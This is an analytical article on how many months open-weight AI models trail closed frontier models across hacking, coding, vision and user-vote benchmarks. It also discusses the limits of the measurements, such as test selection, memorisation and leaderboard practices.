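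If that is right, the average lag can stay flat while open-weight developers catch up quickly in the subject that earns the most money and fall further behind in others. The 15-month figure may be too high, because the first open-weight models probably got so few of the hard coding questions right that their scores were mostly noise. The recent coding lag of one or two months is less likely to be noise, but tuning could explain part of it, since coding tasks are easy to check automatically and therefore easy to imitate in training.

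## The lag in evaluators' own tests of hacking, long tasks and vision

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported test results about level with those of American models two months older. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own results for the model and put the lag at about eight months. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro and the American models itself, on benchmarks it had committed to in advance.

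When one evaluator runs every model, it can give them all the same tasks, budget and agent software (the program that lets a model run commands and see the results). Developers can't leave out bad scores, and the evaluator can write tasks that no developer has seen. But such tasks are expensive to write, so there are usually few of them, and a mistake in the setup can distort every comparison.

Small decisions about how to run a test can change scores a lot. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from the model's developer for the mathematics questions. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower, which is more than the difference between any two of the five models compared.

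### Short hacking tasks and simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and a closed model has always come first. In early June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official there, said open models might be only five to seven months behind, as Figueiredo reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026). In July the institute published its first measurements of the lag, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind.

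The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require only a technical background, 25 require one to three years in security, 19 three to ten years, and 8 more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

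According to AISI, GLM-5.2 kept pace at all four levels of difficulty. But the top level has only eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a longer lag on the hardest tasks.

The upper figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. The network that AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines, and the attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. AISI also has far fewer networks than short tasks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence.

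V4 Pro did worse on the network than the headline range suggests. It finished below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then. Closed models must therefore have passed V4 Pro's level more than seven months before its release.

AISI warns that these results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, or predictions of how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before those jumps.

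In unpublished tests, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave 4 to 8 months, but that was a general figure based on other people's data, so it can't be treated as an earlier measurement in the same series.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's general index, but it still trailed the best closed models at hacking. The British and American institutes tested it together in July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights. On the simulated network, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

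The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models score points for how far they get towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

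The institutes did not state the lag in months, but on ExploitBench K3 was at least about three months behind. In CAISI's tests earlier that month, GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, and both models date from April. The lag could be much longer, but we have not found ExploitBench scores for the closed models of early 2026 that would let us check. K3 also has a wider margin of error than the other models on CAISI's chart of hacking ability, because its position is based on ExploitBench alone.

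### Four measurements of GLM-5.3

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model at hacking and matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch measured this with the Cyber ECI, an index it made for its June article *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* by combining scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. AISI instead wrote its own set of tasks and ran every model on them. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the Cyber ECI includes benchmarks that are not part of the general ECI.

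Epoch's design covers more benchmarks, so one odd test matters less. But most of its fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model can build exploits. AISI's short tasks cover several other skills, and its networks test whether a model can link many steps together. An index of gathered scores is also affected by any differences in how people ran the tests.

The two designs probably differ on the lag by more than their headline figures do. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. If Epoch counted back from that launch, GLM-5.3 is about level with the closed models of January or February. Opus 4.6 came out in February. But GLM-5.2, which is older and weaker than GLM-5.3, had already performed at Opus 4.6's level on AISI's short tasks and CAISI's hacking tests. GLM-5.3 should therefore be less than six months behind on the institutes' tests.

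Anthropic's own tests also point to a shorter lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be luck, so on this measure GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, a model from April, after a little over four months. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Anthropic sells closed models and was arguing that GLM-5.3's release was dangerous, so it had no reason to understate what the model could do.

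Z.ai's results imply no lag on one benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals may have lowered the rivals' scores, because the public versions of leading American models have safeguards that block some hacking work. CAISI gets these switched off for its tests, which Z.ai probably could not do.

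At the other extreme, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which would put GLM-5.3 up to eight months behind.

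So four organisations tested one model on one subject within about three months, and their results imply lags from zero to eight months.

Irregular also found that a model can pass a hacking test partly from memory, a problem that affects most such tests. When it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model partly relied on its memory of the original code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Help Net Security adds that closed models do this too, and that cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it. A newer model may also have been trained on text about flaws that were still unpublished when an older rival was trained. This could make the measured lag too short, since the open-weight model in these comparisons is always the newer one.

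### CAISI's combined score

CAISI tests models on several subjects and combines the results into a single score. Its method resembles the ECI's but uses individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope. CAISI then converts the models' abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

V4 Pro scores 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

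The individual results show where V4 Pro fell behind:

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | software, private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | visual puzzles, semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
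| GPQA Diamond | science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On science and mathematics, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older. Nearly all of its deficit comes from hacking, visual puzzles and PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. DeepSeek's report includes none of these three, which explains most of the disagreement between the lag estimates of two months and eight.

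CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight. ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles, is the only current test of abstract reasoning in the set, so it counts about as much as all three mathematics tests together. A different weighting of the same scores could shorten V4 Pro's lag considerably.

Chance errors matter much less. CAISI's 95% interval for V4 Pro's score is plus or minus 28 points. V4 Pro is about level with GPT-5, so closed models gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. Even if GPT-5's score is equally uncertain, the lag on these tests should be accurate to within about a month.

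Epoch AI's data support CAISI's figure. By the strict rule on the general ECI, V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind, and the model it had failed to pass was also GPT-5. The two methods share some kinds of test, so they aren't fully independent, but CAISI ran its models separately and chose its own weightings.

Two months after V4 Pro, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The measured lag was two months shorter in June than in April, but some of that apparent improvement could come from a change of tests. CAISI no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, in the combined score. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, slightly below V4 Pro's 43.8%.

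Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

CAISI's evaluations of earlier Chinese models are less useful for measuring the lag. In November 2025 CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but said it was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. I found no estimate of either model's lag in months.

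### Long software tasks

The key figure in METR's tests is a model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons for 80% success are about one-fifth as long.

The latest METR result found for a Chinese open-weight model is for Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its 50% horizon was just under an hour and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The lag was therefore a little over eight months.

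This figure does not cover V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. METR has also changed its set of tasks since then, so comparing a newer model with Kimi K2 Thinking would require measuring both on the same version.

Small errors in a time horizon can also change the lag by months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, underestimating a horizon by 25% adds more than two months to the lag. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, the same error adds about one month.

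### Furniture assembly

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a test of visual reasoning that began at a staff retreat. The staff ordered a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave AI models the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step in which each part was first used. The answers are easy to grade, but finding them requires a model to recognise a real object from a line drawing.

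The version that Epoch AI published in September 2026 uses 60 photos from three furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

If each of the 60 photos counts as one question, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The best score rose by about 5 points a month, so an error of that size in one model's score could change the lag by a month, and errors in both the open and the closed model's scores could change it by more. The photos also show only three pieces of furniture, so a model that misreads one manual may get many questions wrong.

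Still, this seven-month lag is hard to explain by training for the test. Developers have had little reason to train models on what the test measures, and the lag is close to CAISI's figures for overall ability.

### Biology and advanced mathematics

No evaluator appears to have published an estimate of the lag in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not measure how much biology the model knows. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, which shows that its safeguards were weaker. FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond include biology, but CAISI does not report a separate biology score for them.

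CAISI's three mathematics tests use problems from American high-school competitions. Every model in its July comparison scored at least 95% on all three, so the tests are too easy to separate the best models. V4 Pro's small lead over Opus 4.6 in May therefore doesn't show that open-weight developers are less than three months behind in mathematics. Research-level problems might separate the models, but no government institute's results on such problems have been found for them.

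### Unequal conditions and national interests

Giving every model the same number of tokens may still be unfair, because a limit disadvantages models that use more tokens per step. AISI checked this for its short tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. No similar check has turned up for the networks, although a limit would matter most for long plans.

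The same number of tokens also costs very different amounts on different models. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

Extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the network once in ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as the best closed models' chance in a single attempt. So the lag in what people can achieve may be shorter than the lag in average performance, at least for those who can tolerate several failures.

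AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it didn't adapt its tools to them. Bad hosting, which worried the WeirdML team, is less of a concern in CAISI's evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI ran both models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its setup.

The institutes also tested the American models with some of their safeguards off. This is right for measuring ability, but ordinary customers can't turn those safeguards off. For someone who wants help with an attack, the practical advantage of closed models may therefore be smaller than the measured one.

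CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and openly takes the American side. It announced its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 under a title that included the words "Shortcomings and Risks", and warned of risks to American national security. Its charts compare American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons are nearly equivalent at present because the best American models are closed and the best Chinese models CAISI has tested are open-weight. They would differ if an American company released the best open-weight model.

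CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw how V4 Pro did. It has also published results unfavourable to American companies. In 2025 it said that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. The best reason to trust its hacking results is that AISI, which works for another government, used different tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, though the lag was longer on AISI's networks.

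### The subjects compared

| Domain | Evaluator | Date | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | July 2026 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Hacking, networks | AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Hacking, networks | AISI | July 2026 | V4 Pro | none; below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
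| Hacking, two main benchmarks | CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Hacking, about fifteen benchmarks | Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | not stated | 6–7 months |
| Five subjects combined | CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| Four subjects combined | CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Long software tasks | METR | November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 8 months |
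| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | not stated | not stated | about 7 months |

The lag in hacking looks a little shorter than in the other subjects, but the table isn't enough to show that it is. Estimates for hacking alone range from 4 months to more than 7, almost as wide a range as across all the subjects, so the choice of test affects the measured lag about as much as the choice of subject.

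Epoch's figure of 6 to 7 months is probably less precise than it looks. In June Epoch used the same index to estimate that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months, with an interval from 1 to 5. If the lag is nearly as uncertain as these estimates, Epoch's result for GLM-5.3 is compatible with both AISI's 4 months and CAISI's 8.

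CAISI's two results for GLM-5.2 allow the cleanest comparison between subjects, since the same people tested the same model with the same tools. CAISI expresses each result as the closed model that GLM-5.2 most resembles. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, where it matched Opus 4.6 from February, and six months behind overall, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December. On Epoch's general index, no closed model set a record between those two releases, so the two-month difference is a single step from one leading model to the next. A small change in GLM-5.2's scores could remove it.

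## The lag in votes by human users

Several forecasting questions relied on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a site opened in May 2023 that ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can keep chatting before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site then reveals the models' names. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes and ranked 427 models.

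### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also suits the ranking of sports teams. Each AI model has a strength, and its chance of winning a vote is its share of the two models' combined strength, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. A model three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins 75% of the time. Arena writes the strengths on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, so the chance that model A beats model B is

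P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

In late November the best closed model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 1,527, and the best open-weight model on Arena's full list, Kimi K3, had 1,487. Closed models held the first 19 places. With a 40-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon should win 56% of its votes against Kimi K3 (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40 ÷ 400)) = 0.56), so a user who tried both a few times might well prefer Kimi K3, which is free.

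### What Stanford's AI Index reported

Stanford University's annual AI Index made the Arena gap widely known. Its 2025 edition reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had shrunk from 8% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the lead had widened to 3.4% by March 2026.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the Index divides the gap by a rating, and the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win exactly as often as before, but the 3.4% would become 2%. Win rates are a better guide:

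| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Rating gap | Votes the closed model should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | not named | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Kimi K3 | 40 | 56% |

The first four rows use Stanford HAI's figures, and the last uses Arena's. The Index gives the February 2025 result only in its comparison of American and Chinese models, but it belongs here too because R1 is open-weight and o1 is closed. The figures also depend on when they were calculated. The 2025 edition put the gap for that month at 1.7%, while the ratings in the 2026 edition put it at 0.4%.

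The drop from 49 points to 40 between March and November is weak evidence that open-weight models caught up a little, because the ratings before and after May come from somewhat different questions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site had been turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two models, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes from them. Those chats tend to have longer and harder prompts.

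### The gap in months

To turn an open model's rating into a lag, we need to know when a closed model first reached that rating. Looking this up on old copies of the board is risky, because Arena recalculates all its ratings as votes come in. The original GPT-4 had 1,322 points in the AI Index's data for 2023 and has 1,288 now. Comparing old and new models on the current board is safer.

On that board Kimi K3 is level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which has about 1,486 points. An old copy of the board, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), shows a similar score, with a Google model in first place at 1,491 on 5 December 2025. Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, so its lag was 7.9 months. If even its one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro counted, the first closed model above it would be Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and the lag would be a little over five months. Kimi K3's rating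 has a margin of error of 4 points, so a one-point difference is far too small to settle which lag is right.

Both figures are longer than Kimi K3's 4.4 months on the ECI. No open-weight model had passed Kimi K3 on Arena by late November, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 1,485 points. The best open-weight model that week roughly matched what closed models had offered a year earlier, or nine and a half months earlier by the strict rule.

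The gap in ratings is small, but the lag is long because closed models have been gaining points slowly. From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, the best closed rating rose by about 6 points a month. In the year after that, it rose by 41 points, or 3.4 a month. At that pace, a 40-point gap equals a lag of about twelve months.

### Why strong models look alike to voters

Epoch AI's index shows no such slowdown, so the slower rise on Arena probably has more to do with the prompts than with the models. Arena describes its main ranking as a test of "everyday chat". Any good model can write a birthday message or summarize an email well, so voters choose between the answers more or less at random.

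Suppose two models answer 80% of prompts equally well, and the closed one wins 80% of the votes on the remaining, harder prompts. Overall it wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56% of the votes, a lead of about 40 rating points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be 241 points. The overall lead therefore greatly understates the difference for anyone whose work consists of hard prompts.

The ratings of closed models show the same flattening. Claude Fable 5 is much stronger on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, in February 2026, but their Arena ratings are 1,504 and 1,503. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest ECI score, 166 according to Epoch AI's *Models*, about 9 points above Kimi K3. Yet no OpenAI model has more than 1,485 points on Arena, so voters like Kimi K3 at least as much as Astra.

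Easy prompts can't be the whole explanation, though. Arena also publishes ratings for prompts about software and IT, where a stronger model should have more chance to stand out, yet the gap there is smaller. Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,549 points and Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1,529, just above GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight developers may have caught up more in coding than elsewhere, which would fit Dborin's figures. But a visitor who asks for a short program and glances at two answers is unlikely to notice the bugs that a harder test would find.

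Voters also respond to style. They can see at once that an answer is long, friendly and neatly laid out, but checking whether it is right takes work. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings based on users' votes measure how persuasive a model's answers are "to typical users on typical queries". A developer can probably copy a leading model's style much more easily than its ability, for example by training on its answers. Style should therefore make the gap look smaller than it is if open-weight developers are the ones copying.

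Arena can remove part of this effect. It adds a term for each feature of style, such as the difference in length between the two answers, to the formula for the chance of winning. It then estimates how much each feature affects the vote and leaves that effect out of the ratings. The AI Index used ratings corrected in this way. In 2026, Arena made similar corrections after finding that voters in the converted chats favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. These corrections work only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and some features, such as flattery, are much harder to measure than length.

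### The Llama 4 variant

A developer can raise a model's rating by tuning it to voters' tastes, as Meta did in April 2025. When Meta announced its open-weight Llama 4 models, it advertised a rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, enough for second place on Arena. But that rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that nobody could download, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and added the public version to the ranking, where it did far worse.

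The public version of Maverick has 1,327 points on the current board, 118 fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the ranking when Llama 4 came out. At that gap, Maverick should lose about two-thirds of the votes between the two models. Stanford HAI notes that critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, and that Meta disputed the claims.

For a few days, a model that wasn't open-weight made open-weight models seem to have nearly caught up with the frontier.

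### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's rules favored a few large companies, mainly in private testing and data. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of spending by these scores. Companies therefore had good reason to exploit any advantage.

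Arena let developers test unreleased models on its visitors and publish only the result they liked best. Meta tried 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. When a developer enters many variants, the best score is partly luck. After 3,000 to 4,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 5 points, so the luckiest of 27 equally good variants should be rated about 10 points too high. Arena itself estimated about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. It said this excess disappears as new votes come in after the release, and it promised to mark some ratings as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes.

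Singh and colleagues suggested that private testing could add 100 points or more. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the variants differed. Arena is right that the simulation can't show how large the effect really is. However, luck is only part of the advantage. Variants that differ in style will also differ in how much voters really like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average one, and fresh votes won't remove that lead. Arena regards this as a real improvement that helps companies find their best model. The chosen variant does please Arena's visitors more, but it may be no better at mathematics or programming.

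Private testing widens the measured gap if closed companies do more of it than open-weight developers, and narrows it if they do less. Large companies have more variants to test, and most of the leading ones keep their models closed, so private testing probably makes open-weight models look further behind. Meta was the exception in 2025, when it was publishing its best models' weights. Arena says any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. It points out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

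The complaint about data is more serious. Each vote produces a real prompt and a judgement on two answers, which a developer can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that four companies had received 62.8% of this data, while 83 open-weight models together had received under 30%. Arena also showed closed models to visitors more often and removed fewer of them. Arena doesn't deny the unequal sampling, but says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer good answers. Since most of the best models are closed, this rule gives their developers more data, which may help them stay ahead.

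The two sides also disagreed about the share of models on the board that were open, which Singh and colleagues put at 8.8% and Arena at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from long-standing confusion over the term "open source", because the lower figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, 500 questions modelled on Arena's prompts. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons without Arena data and 49.9% when 70% of its training data came from Arena. That improvement would be about 200 rating points, five times the present gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.

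Arena objects that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The comparison is also extreme, because every serious developer has some data of this kind, and Arena has published some of its conversations. But even a tenth of the effect would be 20 points, half of the current gap. So while easy prompts and copied style make open-weight models look better on Arena than their general ability justifies, unequal access to data makes them look worse, by an amount nobody has measured.

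## Whether the lag shrank, held steady or grew

Published measurements differ on whether the lag shrank or grew, as well as on its length. Using Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb found that the lag fell from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 3.4 months in June 2026. The WeirdML team timed how long open-weight models took to reach set scores on 17 benchmarks and found that the lag had grown since January 2025. Epoch AI's average lag on the ECI went from three months to four, a change well within the first figure's error.

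A newer calculation shows no clear trend. Artificial Analysis keeps changing its main index, so the engineer Sebastian Raschka scored every model on the first version of its Progress Index instead. He counts from the day people can download the weights. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, 64 days. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only because a month had passed.

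| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI's averages | 3 months (January 2023–October 2025) | 4 months (January–May 2026) | little change |
| Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) | shrank |
| Progress Index, Raschka | 2.3 months (July 2024), 4.3 (January 2025) | 2.1 months (November 2026) | unclear |
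| Tests chosen by period, Cloutier and colleagues | about 17 months (July 2024) | 4.8 months (April 2026) | shrank |
| Marks on 17 benchmarks, WeirdML team | shortest around January 2025 | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private (2026) | grew |
| Average of 18 measures, Dborin | just under 5 months | just under 5 months | level |
| Hacking, AISI | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) | shrank |

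### The same five models on each measure

Comparing a few models across the different measures explains much of the disagreement. The next table gives each model's lag in months at release. The ECI column uses the strict rule, which counts from the release of the first closed model with a higher score. For Kimi K2.6, Artificial Analysis's index gives only a minimum lag. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reports that the model scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then two months old.

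| Open-weight model | Artificial Analysis's index | Progress Index | ECI, strict | Cloutier and colleagues | Single benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | none found | 2.3 | 2.3 | about 17, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 on MMLU, 1 on GPQA Diamond |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 | none found | 3.4 | 7.5, behind GPT-4o | none found |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | none found | 4.3 | 1.1 | over 4.3; did not match o1 | 4.3 at several marks |
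| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | at least 2 | none found | 5.0 | 4.8, behind Opus 4.5 | none found |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | none found | 8.5 | none found | 5 to 9 on ARC-AGI-2, from an unofficial score |

The lag for Llama 3.1 405B ranges from one month to 17. On most tests, it was the first open-weight model to clearly match the original GPT-4, released 16 months earlier. But it was also considerably better than GPT-4, and the closed models closest to it in ability, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were two months and one month old.

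Cloutier and colleagues measure the wait from the first important closed model of a period until an open-weight model passes it. yaroslavvb, Raschka and the strict rule on the ECI instead use the age of a new open-weight model's level of ability, counted from when a closed model first reached it. The two measures can differ a lot when open-weight developers release leading models rarely, with a large improvement each time, as Meta did in 2024, but they nearly agree when good models come out every few weeks. For Kimi K2.6, the wait was 4.8 months and the age was 5.0 months.

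More frequent releases therefore probably explain some of the fall from 17 months to 4.8. The strict lag on the ECI more than doubled from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K2.6.

Most of the disagreement between the ECI and Artificial Analysis's index comes from two DeepSeek models, V3 and V4 Pro. V3's 9.8-month lag is the least trustworthy figure in the table, because the index uses tests from 2026 that are too hard to rank 2024 models reliably. According to HeadTopics, nearly all of Raschka's lags since May 2024 are between two and six months, so a ten-month peak looks doubtful.

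### Starting from DeepSeek V3 or from R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. On the ECI, the strict lag was 3.4 months when V3 came out and had grown to 4.2 months by the day before R1's release, which cut it to 1.1 months. The lag with Kimi K2.6 was about 50% longer than with V3 and more than four times as long as with R1, so the measured growth depends on which model is the baseline.

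yaroslavvb's decline starts from V3, which has the widest lag in that series, and the WeirdML team's growth starts around R1, when the lag was at its shortest. A series that merely goes up and down will appear to fall from its highest point and rise from its lowest.

Averaging over whole periods makes the choice of release matter less. For each day, we can take the best open-weight model so far and count back to the release of the first closed model with a higher score. The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, with those from September for the summer, give these averages:

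| Period | Average strict lag on the ECI |
|---|---|
| 1 January–22 July 2024 | at least 13 months |
| 23 July–31 December 2024 | about 4 months |
| January–June 2025 | about 4 months |
| July–December 2025 | about 6 months |
| 1 January–28 May 2026 | about 7 months |
| 29 May–1 September 2026 | about 6 months |

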